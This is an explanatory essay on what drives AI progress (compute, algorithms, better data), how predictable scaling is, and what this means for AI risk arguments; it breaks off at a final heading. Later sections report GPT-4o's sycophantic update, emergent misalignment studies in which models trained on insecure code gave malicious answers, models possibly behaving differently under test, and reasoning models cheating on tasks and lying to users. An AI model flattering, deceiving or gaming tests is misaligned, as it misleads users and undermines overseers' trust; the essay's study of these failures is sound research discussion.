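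Questions about what would have happened without the transformer, or without more compute, have definite answers, but researchers can only estimate them. On these curves, an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP would be no better than a transformer trained with about 3 × 10¹⁹, so more than 99% of the compute would be wasted. A transformer trained with at most 10¹⁶ FLOP would be much worse than either model.

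*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example of how one cause can depend on the other:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose $A$ and $T$ both start at 10, which gives a capability of 100. Raising only $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing, because the smaller number is still 10. Raising only $T$ to 1,000 increases capability to 10,000, and then raising $A$ to 1,000 as well multiplies it by another 100. Better algorithms therefore account for none of the total gain if they come first and half of it, on a logarithmic scale, if they come second. If compute stopped growing in such a world, capability would eventually stop improving even if researchers kept inventing better algorithms.

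## Better data as a third answer

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better training text. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of this progress comes from better data, and that forecasters should count compute, algorithms and data separately. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers this the best case yet for the data explanation.

Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. Their network designs and training methods are practically identical, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge also thinks a model the size of GPT-4 would have done much worse on every benchmark if OpenAI had trained it on text like GPT-3's. Nobody has released such a model, so people can easily mistake the effect of better text for an effect of size.

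Millidge does count reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a major algorithmic advance, but adds that it depends heavily on having the right problems.

### How developers improve data

OpenAI threw away most of the web pages it collected for GPT-3, so the commentator roon was exaggerating in 2022 when he wrote that researchers now fed their models "whole mountains of barely filtered, mostly unedited scrapes of the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2022). Filters have become much stricter since then. DCLM-Baseline, a public dataset, keeps about 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens from the Common Crawl archive. Simple rules remove pages that are repetitive or not in English, and a small classifier then picks the pages that look most useful.

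Developers also train on synthetic text generated by other models, partly to restate the same facts in many ways. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments, a model trained on a fact in identical wording, even 100 times, often still couldn't answer questions about it. The model could use the fact when the training text stated it in varied ways.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can save a lot of compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

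Finally, developers choose or write text that resembles the tasks they want a model to do, so "better" data is partly data that suits the benchmarks. Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares the model to a student raised entirely to pass one exam. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark covers those.

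### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data with equal compute, and expected the data to matter more. Patel published an experiment much like this in 2026. To represent each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a public text collection and a public model recipe, which covers the network design, the starting parameters and the way training adjusts them. They trained combinations of recipes and collections at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the best model size for each, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

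| | 2019 | 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Text collection | OpenWebText | UltraFineWeb | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Both together | | | about 15 times | 1.57 times |

The gains are compute-equivalent gains, and the first two are for the largest budget. Better text contributed 3.24 times as much as better recipes.

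At one budget, 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the experimenters trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variance in scores. So a newer recipe helped about as much on old text as on new, and most of the benefit of either change didn't depend on the other. The remaining 12% includes random noise, since they trained each combination only once.

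The gains in compute don't combine as simply. Multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12.0 gives 44, but switching both the recipe and the text produced a gain of only about 15. This can happen because equal increases in score need not require equal multiples of compute. For the same reason, the two separate gains can't be treated as shares of a total.

The largest training run in this experiment used only slightly more compute than Epoch AI's estimate for the 2017 transformer, and about a two-hundredth of its estimate for GPT-2. The choice of tests also affected the results. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because such material is little help with simple multiple-choice questions. The experiment didn't cover reasoning training, synthetic text or data from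 paid experts, some of the main ways developers have improved data recently.

They also warn against concluding that research on models hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was making large amounts of compute usable. As networks and clusters grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become impossibly slow. A change that prevents such failures may be essential at 10²⁵ FLOP even if it makes no difference at 10¹⁹. The figure of 3.7 therefore probably understates the value of better recipes at the frontier.

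### Filtering with more compute

The value of better text may also change with scale, but in the opposite direction. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as it helped. At low budgets, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, even though they measured loss on cleaner text.

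The strictest filter left only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so the unfiltered text gave better results partly because there was much more of it. Large developers face a similar choice, since the supply of web text is limited and repeating it brings diminishing returns.

Mohri and colleagues then added other web pages to the training data, with the words in random order. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the scrambled pages than without them, but small models did worse. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a larger model can learn from this while also learning normal word order. The researchers expect false statements to harm models of any size, but in a brief check of web pages related to exam questions, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it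 by more than ten to one.

The more text there was to filter, the more training it took before the unfiltered version produced the better model. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive of 240 trillion, and estimated that training without a filter would become best at around 10³⁰ FLOP. If the model were trained on the whole archive four times, the $6ND$ rule implies that it would have about 170 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as GPT-3. The training would take about a thousand times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's, an increase that would take a little over four years at fivefold growth per year.

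Until then, filtering should still help. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports significantly better results on eight tests when Google's Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens instead of a random sample. *Physics of Language Models* cites Nvidia runs that each trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Each run used about 5,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the experiment that Patel published. The average score on ten tests was 60.1 with the best of three filtered collections and 53.2 with the worst. This difference was larger than the gain from the new network component that *Physics of Language Models* introduces.

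Filtering's advantage appears to shrink as compute grows, unlike the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, which increases. If so, the twelvefold gain from data would be smaller in a frontier run. But the result applies only to filtering existing text, and even the unfiltered web doesn't contain demonstrations of work that nobody wrote down.

### How much the MIT study leaves for data

Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gains to specific changes in algorithms, but their experiments did not test better data. Their first preprint gave a total gain of 6,930-fold, which they later revised to 3,360-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues is 3.2 times the first total and 6.5 times the revised one. If better data explained all of the difference, it would account for 12% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale using the first total, or 19% using the revised one.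 Such small shares seem hard to reconcile with an experiment in which data mattered more than models.

But the two studies cover different changes. Most of the gain in the MIT study came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and the experiment that Patel published begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Most of the rest came from DeepMind's correction of how to divide compute between model size and text. The experiment couldn't measure that gain either, because the experimenters chose the best division for every recipe. The two studies roughly agree on the remaining refinements. Gundlach and colleagues found less than a tenfold gain, and the experiment found a 3.7-fold gain.

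They also measured different things. The MIT study used loss on a fixed collection of web text, while the experiment used test scores. Training on thousands of worked mathematics problems can greatly improve a model's mathematics without making it any better at predicting ordinary web pages. One of the MIT study's co-authors has cautioned that the study doesn't explain improvements in capability generally or show that data must account for the rest of the gain.

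Ho doubts that either explanation fully fits the evidence. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. But he wrote in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than algorithms whose value depends on larger training runs do.

### What laboratories pay for data

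Much of the newer data comes from paid professionals. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Each task took hours. With such a list, a program can grade work that has no single correct answer, such as a financial analysis. Mercor, the company that ran the project, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour for this kind of work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

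Laboratories also buy reinforcement learning environments, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program in which a model can practise. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in or close to this industry for Epoch AI. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Each task in an environment usually costs $200 to $2,000. By one company's estimate, a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train a model on that task, so a badly made task can waste more money on compute than the task itself cost.

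OpenAI planned to spend a total of about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030, according to the news site ForkLog. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of large models, and pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to reporting by The Information relayed in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The six largest Chinese laboratories pay American data companies about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

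Compute costs much more than data. Barber and Denain's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $9.5 billion on R&D compute in 2025, nearly ten times its planned spending on experts and environments. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

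These amounts don't show how much the data contributed, because a cheap input can still be indispensable. One sceptic of the data explanation guesses that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company had only $100 million a year to spend on data that people write or label. The sceptic thinks environments improved more because of better AI and research on how to make them than because of payments to experts. Models have also kept improving at mathematics and computer security, although Anthropic doesn't seem to employ large numbers of experts to label data in those fields.

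### Insight, labour or more scaling

Whether better data supports the ideas reading depends on how developers get it. A better filter is a new method that saves compute, so it counts as an idea. The finding that models can use facts more easily after training on them in varied forms is closer to an insight about learning. But much of this research involves training on different data and comparing the scores, and Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could do a lot of it. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that laboratories check purchased data in a similar way and stop buying from suppliers whose data turns out to be poor. Developers can learn what works this way without necessarily learning why.

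When lawyers write grading criteria, or programmers copy a website, the main input is labour. SemiAnalysis describes much of the work on environments as rote software engineering, which laboratories often outsource. Neither compute nor ideas explains this kind of progress well. It takes no new theory of intelligence, but it requires people to supply knowledge field by field, which Hanson expected and Sutton warned against. Millidge likens it to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which people had to write out specialists' knowledge as rules. Today's experts instead provide examples and tests, and models learn from these through a general training method.

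This source of progress may also get harder to use as models improve. A linguistics expert told Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, that he could once think of three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 couldn't do, but that finding such tasks was harder with GPT-5. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that most improvements so far have extracted quality that already existed in people's minds and in what they had made. To surpass the best human work, AI would have to construct better examples itself. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, partly because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

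Synthetic data fits the no-insight reading best, because it lets a company turn compute into training data. A model can attempt a problem many times, and developers can train its successor on the successful attempts. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Patel's website, attributes most of the recent improvement to more and better data and to the growing compute that developers use to produce it. So when a larger model wrote the training data, some of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute the developer used earlier.

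## Knowing how to make a model and knowing what it does

Developers can quite reliably turn compute, better algorithms and better data into a more capable model. They know much less about why this works or how the finished model will behave.

OpenAI demonstrated this reliability with GPT-4, accurately forecasting the model's loss and some other aspects of its performance from training runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, each of those runs used no more than about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 used. A small run is a poor guide to a large one if the large one becomes unstable, so OpenAI had to develop training methods that behave predictably at very different scales.

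### From loss to skills

Users care about what a model can do, which is harder to forecast than loss. In the best case, the score $y$ on a task follows a simple curve as the loss $L$ falls:

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

Researchers fit the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ to small models, then use those constants to predict a larger model's score from its expected loss.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often this works. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. A jump that happens only in larger models is hard to predict from small ones.

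The shape of the curve also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as loss improved in one study, but followed a clean curve in another. The two studies differed in several ways, including how many answers the models had to choose from. Results can also depend on the text used to measure loss. On a reading comprehension test, one collection of training text looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

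*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. If three wrong answers share the rest equally, each gets about 23% and the model answers correctly. If one of them gets 40%, the model answers incorrectly. The penalty depends only on the probability of the right answer, so it is 1.20 in both cases. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how much probability each wrong answer will get.

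Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two existing projects, and they think better techniques may overcome some of these problems. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small runs can predict, cites a more encouraging finding that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the network's size and design change. A company that compares its own runs on the same text can therefore make better forecasts than someone who compares models from different companies. But developers keep changing their data to improve their models.

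### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, six months after the transformer paper, Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and compared the field to alchemy in his acceptance talk. He had prepared the talk with Benjamin Recht, his co-author on the winning paper. They worried about a growing gap between how well the field's techniques worked and how well anyone understood them.

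One of their examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales numbers inside a network during training. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up on Recht's website, praised the technique's results but repeated that they didn't understand it. In another example, changing only the order in which a computer added numbers led gradient descent to a very different network. The follow-up withdrew part of the evidence because one dramatic failure had come from a software bug that rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1. It also suggested that gradient descent succeeds because practitioners keep adjusting their networks until it can train them.

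Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the airplane preceded aerodynamics. He likened Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who helped found its theory decades later. He thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous because it had already helped drive researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. The networks often worked well, but nobody could prove that training would converge.

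In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that more mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what people like LeCun had picked up by training many networks. The follow-up made the same point and called for physics-style experiments, in which researchers change one thing at a time to find out why something happens.

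The two sides agreed that the theory was missing, and later events supported both. OpenAI built GPT-3 without a theory of why scaling worked, as LeCun would have expected. But OpenAI's bad advice about model size misled developers for two years, and researchers learned what had gone wrong only by running the kind of controlled experiment that Rahimi and Recht wanted.

### Deep learning theory in 2026

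Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory has begun to take shape, but they still describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science" and concede that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

They also write that nobody knows why loss follows a power law, or what determines the exponent. There are several candidate explanations. In one kind, predicting text requires a great many separate skills, and the $k$-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If a network has learned the $n$ most common skills, the loss that remains is proportional to

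$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law in $n$. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent of 0.076 that OpenAI measured in 2020 would mean that $\alpha$ is 0.076. But this doesn't explain why skills have that distribution. Other explanations are based on the geometry of the data or on how networks store many concepts in limited space. None of them can reliably predict the exponent for a realistic network before training.

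Theorists have had more success with the training process. Imagine a valley in the loss with the shape $L = \tfrac{1}{2}sx^2$, where $s$ measures how sharply it curves. One step of gradient descent gives

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta s x = (1 - \eta s)\,x$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away on the other side, so training should fail. In experiments, the curvature of real networks rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there. Theorists have worked out why. Real valleys are not perfect parabolas, and the overshooting itself pushes the network towards flatter regions, where the steps are stable again. Their equations closely match measured training runs. So far, the explanation is most complete for a simple form of gradient descent that uses all the training data at every step, which developers of language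 models don't do.

Theory has also saved developers some trial and error. Researchers worked out how the step size should change as a network gets wider, so developers can find a good setting on a small network and reuse it on a large one. But the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the technique works so well on real ones.

These results concern averages, such as loss and curvature. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of this kind is too low-level to explain by itself what a network's internal numbers mean. Such a theory would not have helped OpenAI foresee the problem with its most widely used model's behaviour in April 2025.

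### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

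The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The table shows how this can happen, using invented scores for two answers to the same question. The total is the main reward plus a weight times the user feedback.

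| Answer | Main reward | User feedback | Total, weight 0.3 | Total, weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

At the lower weight, training favours the honest answer. At the higher weight, it favours the flattering one, although the main reward hasn't changed.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

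OpenAI knew which rewards it had used and could read every parameter of the model. It also knew that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. But it couldn't calculate how strongly the combined changes would affect the model, and found out from two days of public use.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

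OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They trained one copy of GPT-4o on insecure answers to 6,000 requests for Python code and another on secure ones. They also trained copies on good or bad advice in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. They asked all the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

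The models trained on insecure code or bad advice became broadly misaligned, while those trained on secure code or good advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect, even though the model received only scores, not examples of bad answers.

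The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depended on the subject. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only when three quarters of the code was insecure. It was also easy to reverse, since training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, though some bad behaviour remained on a broader set of tests after more training.

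Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and that training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because such a character would write that code. For example, suppose the model starts out 99% an ordinary programmer, who writes insecure code 5% of the time, and 1% a malicious one, who does so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one insecure example raises the malicious share to 15%, a second to 77% and a third to 98%. Gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation shows why a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour on every subject.

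Later studies measured the effect with other models and other questions, so the rates in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 26.8% |
| Finance | 34.5% |
| Sports | 27.3% |
| Insecure code, in an earlier study | 4.0% |
| Harmless preferences about art and beauty | 5.9% |
| Harmless but crude preferences about bodily functions | 4.5% |

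The first three figures come from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which used 1,344 answers from each model. The others come from *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) and count only coherent answers. In the second half of the table, where rates are low, unusual but harmless training data had about as large an effect as insecure code. This weakens the simplest explanation, that a model turns malicious because it learned from wrongdoing. At low rates, the test may partly measure how much the training has disrupted the model. Wang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after they trained it on harmless text written by people. Disruption is a less convincing explanation for rates of around 30%.

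Developers can't always prevent such surprises by reading the training data. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code generated only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed those with sinister associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned.

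### What interpretability can show

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network has learned by examining the numbers inside it. Wang and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the long list of numbers in one layer, $h$, as a sum of a few meaningful parts:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Only a few of the 2.1 million features are active at once. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most.

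Researchers compared the features of GPT-4o before and after training on bad data, selected 1,000 that had become more active, and tested each by adding its direction to the model's internal activations as it wrote. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

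Among the models compared, the feature also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers to the test questions.

The researchers pointed out that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that reliably produced it, and were comparing a model with a copy that had received only brief extra training. When they searched without the test questions, looking only at how the model processed its training data, the feature was still among the 100 that had changed most. But to confirm that a feature caused misbehaviour, they had to know which misbehaviour to look for. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about how often the method would find a problem nobody suspected.

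*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence that the malicious character exists before the bad training. It identified the relevant directions in a model before it was misaligned, and compared their effects with those of random directions. This fits earlier evidence that post-training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, which can include things its developers never wanted.

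Simon and colleagues describe interpretability in 2026 as "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a mechanistic explanation, and basic assumptions, such as the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activation space, still lack a firm foundation. Researchers are also split between those who hope to explain networks fully and those who mainly want tools for particular problems. They can now find and change some causes of a model's behaviour, but they can't produce a complete list of what it has learned.

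### Grown minds, steam engines and drugs

Yudkowsky and Soares think this ignorance follows from how developers make models. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book, compares a trained model to a squirrel. Squirrels hoard nuts without knowing that food will be scarce in winter. An instinct to hoard worked well enough and was much easier for evolution to find than a brain that could plan for winter. Gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves the measured behaviour. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, developers wanted a model that helps people but seem to have got one with an impulse to flatter.

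They add that training data is often consistent with two different goals, since people give a thumbs-up both to answers that help them and to answers they only believe are helpful. They conclude that the people who train AI play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer, and that a far more capable AI made this way would pursue goals nobody intended.

The GPT-4o update fits this account well, since OpenAI thinks that rewarding users' approval probably contributed to the flattery. But unlike natural selection, developers can notice a fault and correct it within a week. They can change the reward, retrain the model and sometimes find the responsible feature. The comparison with evolution is therefore strongest for faults that developers haven't noticed.

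One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares applies LeCun's examples about research to safety. People used steam engines long before thermodynamics, and they took aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists learned how it relieves pain. Testing and experience made such things acceptably safe without a complete explanation of how they worked.

Testing can replace theory in some cases. If a model fails with probability $p$ each time, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which equals 5% when $p \approx 3/n$. So if a model passes 3,000 tests in a row, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than one time in a thousand, without knowing anything about how it works. Drug trials rely on the same kind of reasoning. In both cases, the tests must resemble real use and the testers must be able to recognise a failure.

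OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did not meet the second condition. They recorded whether people liked the model, which is a poor way to detect flattery, just as asking patients only whether they enjoyed a medicine would miss many of its side effects. This kind of mistake can be corrected. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour. Engineers and drug regulators have also learned from failures in this way.

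The first condition is harder to meet for a general-purpose model. A drug is approved for specific uses at specific doses, but people can ask a chatbot about anything. A company that had trained a model on insecure code would naturally test the code the model writes, but might never ask the model what it would do as ruler of the world. Developers also replace their models every few months, and the results for one version may not apply to the next. Unlike a boiler under inspection, a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

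The comparison also assumes that people survive the failures and can learn from them. Exploding boilers killed many people, but engineers could examine the wreckage and build better boilers. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI so capable that nobody could correct it after its first serious failure. Developers would have to judge the safety of such a system from tests of weaker models, and even ordinary test scores often change unpredictably as models improve.

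## Whether dependence on ideas weakens the risk argument

One premise of the argument about AI risk is that developers can build a very capable system before anyone understands it. If large advances depend on new ideas, this may seem less likely, since people often learn something from inventing things. But the premise could mean any of three claims:

- Developers need no new ideas. More compute and the methods they already have are enough.
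- Developers need new ideas, but none about how intelligence works.
- Whatever ideas developers need, having them doesn't bring an understanding of what a trained model has learned or how it will behave.

### The three claims and the record

Developers needed new ideas between 2017 and 2026. GPT-3 comes closest to an advance without new ideas, but it was a transformer, and an LSTM would probably have needed far more compute to match it. Raters also preferred the outputs of a much smaller model trained on human feedback over GPT-3's. Even so, developers may need no new ideas from now on. Their past need for inventions doesn't rule this out, because researchers may already have made the last one they need.

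The record much better supports the claim that none of the ideas had to be about how intelligence works. The transformer was designed to process a whole passage at once. DeepMind worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, and DeepSeek built on a learning rule from 1992. OpenAI's finding that text prediction teaches a model many other tasks comes closest to an exception, but it showed where abilities can come from, not how the network produces them.

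The risk argument depends only on the claim that trained models are poorly understood. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think new ideas matter enough that governments should restrict AI research, as they propose in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. But they worry because training automatically sets up to trillions of parameters, and nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. This would be just as worrying if the training method had taken great ingenuity to invent.

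The cases support this claim too. OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-4o, but the model's flattery still surprised it. However, the claim also covers ideas that nobody has had yet, and a future method might produce models that are easier to understand. Reasoning training already helps a little, because people can read the steps the model writes out. But DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for its format and final answer, so the training did not directly reward an accurate account of how the model had reached that answer.

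### Progress might stall

If progress depends on ideas, it could stop for years while a necessary idea is missing, which would give people time to study existing models. Joar Skalse collected ten arguments for doubting that scale is enough in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay from the months after ChatGPT's release. Skalse was responding to the view that perfect text prediction would require general intelligence, and that larger models will eventually reach it because prediction improves smoothly with scale.

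Skalse objects that the same reasoning applies to a program that stores its training text in an enormous table and looks up what came next. With enough text and storage, this program would also predict arbitrarily well, but nobody could ever build a large enough one. Skalse also uses the comparison of a ladder, which gets you higher in exact proportion to the material you use but won't get you to the moon. A method therefore has to both improve smoothly and reach the goal with a feasible amount of compute and data.

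Methods can also work well on an easy version of a problem and fail on a harder one. Decision trees, which sort things by asking a series of simple questions, can correctly classify 45% of the pictures in a standard collection, but Skalse says they can't reach 99%. Searching through possible moves using clever rules was enough to beat any human at chess, but not at Go. Skalse also points out that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn continuously, and thinks solving this probably requires an idea nobody has had.

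These arguments show that the case for scaling is incomplete, but they don't establish where language models will stop improving. Some of the evidence is dated, such as GPT-3's inability to solve a small maze described in words. Skalse didn't think any of the arguments strongly refuted the scaling view, and assigned substantial probability to both fast and slow progress.

In the comments, a reader answered that InstructGPT had shown how "comparably minor things added on top" of a language model can bring huge gains. Skalse agreed, but asked whether the field would still need breakthroughs that nobody could foresee. Later reasoning models fit the reader's view better, because they brought large gains by combining existing techniques, probably with little extra training compute.

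Little time may remain once somebody finds a missing combination. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. A stall would give safety researchers time, but they wouldn't know how much, and the stall might end without warning.

### Inventors might understand what they make

Having to invent a method may not lead people to understand the result, although that is another hope. The transformer's inventors could explain why it trained quickly, but researchers found many other improvements by trying things and keeping what worked. Companies can also copy a method without learning whatever its inventors knew, and they increasingly get ideas from AI.

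The risk argument might hold even if progress depends on a deep insight. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who questioned estimates of algorithmic progress, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a nearly uniform learning system that starts out random. Its design has to fit into a small genome, yet people have used it to invent farming, science and rockets.

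A working theory of the cortex would be the kind of insight about intelligence that the record lacks. But Byrnes expects an AI based on it to be much harder to align than a language model, and more prone to scheming and deception. The theory would explain how the system learns, but its knowledge and goals would also depend on its experience. Byrnes thinks researchers can prepare by studying the brain now, so the theory might at least give them a better starting point.

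### Some ideas improve capability and control together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-3 more useful and more likely to do what people asked. Customers want models that follow instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to look for similar ideas. If progress depends on such ideas, control might improve along with capability, even if nobody understands the models' parameters.

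This is the best argument that dependence on ideas lowers the risk, because it doesn't assume that inventors learn how their models work. But it applies only to some ideas. Training on problems with checkable answers greatly improved reasoning, yet Scher and colleagues report that current models, especially reasoning models, tend to cheat on their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Even human feedback can go wrong, as it probably did with GPT-4o's flattery, and it controls behaviour only as well as the people giving it can judge that behaviour.

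### A missing idea might bring a sudden jump

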